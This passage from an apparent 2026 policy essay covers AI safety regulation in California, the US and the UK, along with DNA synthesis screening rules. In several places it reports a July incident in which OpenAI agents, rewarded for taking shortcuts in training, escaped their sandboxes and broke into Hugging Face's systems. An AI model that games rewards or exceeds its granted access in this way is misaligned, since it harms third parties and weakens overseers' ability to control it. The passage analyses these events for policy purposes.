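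Newsom then ordered state agencies to propose stronger rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the order as a response to public alarm and notes that it revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, sets out the agencies' recommendations. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training and development as well as after release. It would also expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

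These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Tests during training would cover models that no customer ever uses. A state's power to order a company to switch off its agents would have been less useful in July, because OpenAI did not recognise its part in the attack until a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

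OpenAI's own proposal also relies on notice that can come too late. The company opposed SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that it now wants California to strengthen SB 53. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposes that if a model breaks into another organisation's systems during testing and gains significant access to protected data, the developer should have to tell the victim promptly in writing. This would clearly cover Hugging Face, but the notice would have arrived after Hugging Face had found the intruder and announced the attack. A duty to notify victims therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents, which OpenAI also supports.

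California's recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which they describe as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If a cap used this definition, a company might avoid it by having one employee approve each design, even if that employee barely understood it. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. Unless the legislature defined it, the cap might never apply to any company.

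### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with their developers. It cannot require a company to submit a model, stop a company from releasing one, or make a company report an incident like the one in July.

When testing is voluntary, a company may be more open with testers because they cannot punish it, and the testers can change their methods without waiting for a new law. But a company that is racing a competitor can give testers less time or refuse testing altogether. In 2025, according to Clymer and colleagues, the American and British institutes assessed models only before release to outside users and had no way to track models used inside companies.

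Lehane wants Congress to make testing and independent assessment compulsory for the few companies with the most capable models. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewarded OpenAI's agents for taking shortcuts. Arnold and Llerena also see a role for the federal government, because states often lack the expertise and authority to deal with national security threats.

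President Trump wants to speed up AI development, and Kuang reports that he dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". Yet in June his government used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government can evidently block a model without a new AI law, but export controls do not provide for regular safety tests or incident reports.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

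The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the companies that fear each other most. Including both countries also makes the compact hard to negotiate, and a statement of principles would not by itself oblige any company to report an attack. The compact could still help if governments agreed on a definition of a serious incident and wrote it into their own laws.

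In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham indicated international principles should come first. If Britain acted first, its companies might face stricter rules than their rivals. But Britain will find it harder to persuade other countries to adopt compulsory checks if its own are voluntary, and a domestic law could apply to companies operating in Britain whether or not the G20 agreed.

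### DNA synthesis screening

A scientist who needs a particular piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it back. Chan and colleagues call this step an important control point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. A check here works the same way whether the design came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a person.

Companies that screen DNA orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. They also check who the customer is and, if the order raises concerns, whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Some laboratories make DNA on their own benchtop machines and do not have to send each order to an outside company. The manufacturers of those machines therefore need to check the buyers and build safeguards into the equipment.

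A 2024 US government framework describes how to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The government tied it to federal research funding rather than imposing it on every company that sells DNA. Britain issued voluntary guidance the same year, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

California went further when Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026. Most Californian laws signed that year take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in California, or sell them to customers there, must follow the federal framework, including everything it says they "should" do, and publish a statement that they comply. OpenAI supported the bill.

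Some gaps remain:

- A company outside California that sells only to customers elsewhere does not have to comply.
- Companies vouch for themselves, and the law does not require an independent check.
- Parts of the framework that were due to start on or after 13 October 2026 have no effect under the law until a year later.
- The law adopts the September 2024 version of the framework. A future president cannot weaken California's rules by weakening the framework, but improvements will not apply either unless the state legislature adopts them.
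- Screening software has often relied on similarity to known threats. Chan and colleagues warn that it may not recognise an AI design with a dangerous function and an unfamiliar sequence.

The maximum penalty is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a violation lasting a year. This is a serious sum for a small DNA company, but only the attorney general can bring a case, and only after finding out about the violation. Inspectors could send companies harmless test orders that should trigger a check, which would be better evidence of compliance than a statement on a website.

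### Blocking lone attackers and deterring states

Chan and colleagues argue for several layers of defence, with duties that increase with a tool's dangerous capabilities. AI developers, laboratories and DNA suppliers would share these duties. They cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so restrictions on a few large AI companies would leave many tools unrestricted.

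Several imperfect checks can be much better than one. If three checks each stop 70% of attempts and fail independently, 2.7% of attempts get through all three (0.3³). In practice the failures may be related, because a false identity that fools an AI company may also fool a cloud laboratory and a DNA supplier.

Layered safeguards work best against people who depend on others. A lone attacker with no laboratory needs others to provide materials, equipment and perhaps advice, and any of those suppliers can refuse. According to Chan and colleagues, AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with problems, while organised groups can combine that help with their own skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms, though even slight help could matter to them.

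A state can also make its own DNA and give its scientists genuine credentials, so no supplier can stop it. Other governments have to deter it by making discovery likely and the consequences severe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate to check that its members comply. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program, Biopreparat, while it was a member.

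The division between blocking individuals and deterring states is useful but oversimplified. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, was an individual with access to a government laboratory, so refusing to supply outsiders would not have stopped him. Deterrence can also fail when nobody can establish which state was responsible for an attack.

### Cost and competition

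The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing laws because they could add to a patchwork of state rules. A company that has to satisfy fifty states might spend more on paperwork than on safety. So far the states have largely copied one another's definitions, which keeps costs down, but the definition they copied probably did not cover the July attack.

Arnold and Llerena suggest making reporting less burdensome by letting companies send a short notice during an emergency and a full report afterwards, and report less urgent matters at regular intervals. Lehane would apply the main safety rules only to the handful of companies with the most capable models, which can afford them. This would spare small developers, but any fixed cut-off will miss some dangerous systems, particularly in biology, where even a small, specialised model can be dangerous.

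Others object that strict rules will help foreign competitors or protect the companies that are already ahead. Lehane replies that the leading laboratories now mostly write their own rules, so public standards would reduce their power. His point is fair, but OpenAI is one of those companies and can pay for audits more easily than a new rival. A national law is less able to address the worry about foreign competitors, which is why the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want international rules. Chinese and Western researchers agreed on basic safeguards in *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, but they were not negotiating for their governments.

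### Secrecy and enforcement

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests because companies worry that reports to the government will reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. California can share the reports with the governor and legislature, but CalMatters (2025) reports that parts of those copies may be blacked out. From 2027, the state will publish its own report on the incidents reported to it.

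This protects companies, but it keeps useful information from people who could act on it. Engineers outside OpenAI learned a great deal from the public accounts of the July attack, and some used them to criticise OpenAI's sandboxes. Arnold and Llerena want governments to warn companies that have the same vulnerability, and to publish more where it is safe. An agency could describe in general terms how an agent escaped, without publishing the developer's code or the details of an unrepaired flaw.

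Enforcement is difficult because the state mostly knows only what companies choose to tell it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A regulator that receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or companies failed to report them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which helps. Auditors could also compare a sample of a company's internal alerts with the incidents it reported.

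Auditors would need the right to choose what they examine. The outside investigators of the July attack agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked, and OpenAI chose which 18 days they covered. Members of Congress asked the company for important records and got little. A government investigator with legal powers could have demanded the records, including those from May, when the first warning signs appeared.
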